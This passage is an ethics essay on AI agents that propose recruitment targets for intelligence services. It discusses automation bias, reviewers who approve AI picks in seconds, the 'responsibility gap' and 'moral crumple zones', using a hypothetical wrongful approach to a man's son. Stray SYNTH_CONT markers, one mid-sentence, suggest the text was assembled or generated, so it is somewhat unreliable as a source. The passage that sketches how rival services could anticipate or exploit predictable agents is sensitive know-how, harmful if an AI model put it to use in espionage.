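The best argument against letting agents propose targets is that a sign-off comes too late to restore the judgement the agent has replaced. An officer who picks someone using her own knowledge of a ministry has reasons for her choice, but if she starts from a score, she has to find reasons to disagree, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many people don't. If she doesn't know why the software chose someone, she can't explain the choice to an inspector. SCSP acknowledges that problem, although it would let agents propose targets.

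In the opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a signature on each strike reveals very little when software generates thousands of targets and people approve them in seconds. He also argues that greater precision encouraged the army to strike more often. The same could happen in nonviolent espionage. A service that halves its error rate but approaches ten times as many people will approach five times as many wrong people.

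An agent's choices might also be predictable. Mulligan warns that rival services could use the same AI tools to anticipate where a case officer will hold a meeting, and he recommends independent, idiosyncratic human judgement for planning meetings. His argument about places extends to people. A security service that ran a similar agent on its own officials could see who would be flagged, then watch them or plant someone posing as a malcontent among them.

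Banning AI agents from selecting targets has drawbacks. Case officers also choose the wrong people, and they tend to look among people they happen to meet. A careful AI agent might warn them that a promising contact is a journalist. It is also hard to say where selection begins, since any search engine that ranks a ministry's staff influences whom the officer notices.

This position needs evidence from a controlled comparison in which officers review the same files, including some planted wrong candidates, with and without an agent's recommendation. If officers with full records and plenty of time still accepted many more of the wrong people when an agent recommended them, approval would be a weak safeguard even in good conditions. The service would also have to show that officers searching on their own caused less harm overall. Some people object on principle to choosing a human being by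 score, however accurate. No experiment could settle that objection, because it depends on whether a person is owed a decision by somebody who can give reasons.

### When the reviewer could not have known

Suppose an officer approves the approach to Havel's son, and the security service arrests him. Who is to blame depends on what she could have found out.

If the file contained both birth years and the reviewer had 20 minutes to read it, much of the fault is hers. If the agent left the conflicting year out of its summary and she had no access to the original records, she could not have found the mistake, so the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the review that way or decided that 20 seconds was enough. If no available record distinguished the two men, perhaps nobody was at fault.

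Andreas Matthias called such cases a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it can be unfair to blame them for it. The gap is narrower here than it first appears, because people still chose to use the agent, set its threshold and decided how many names one officer would review. They can be criticised for each of those choices because the effects were predictable enough.

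Human approval also risks putting the blame on the most visible person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer given a week and a half to clear 10,089 names would be in that position, and her signature would protect the officials who set the workload.

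A reviewer who could not have known about the mistake may still have known that she had no way to check for one. If she knew that and chose to sign anyway, it is fair to ask why she didn't refuse or report the problem. How much blame she deserves depends on how realistic it was to refuse. An officer whose superiors shout at her for more targets has less freedom to refuse than one whose service records refusals and protects the people who make them.

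SCSP's proposal to name a responsible officer works better if that officer also controls how reviews are done. A station chief who must answer for every approach to the wrong person, and who can shorten the target list or stop the AI agent, has a reason to make sure the reviews are genuine. If she can do neither, naming her only determines who will be blamed for mistakes.

Even if every official acted reasonably and no one deserves punishment, the service could still owe Havel's son legal help, money or a way out of the country. It chose to run the search, and its mistake harmed him. But offering help might confirm his link to a foreign service and make his position worse, and because the operation is secret, he may not know whom to ask.
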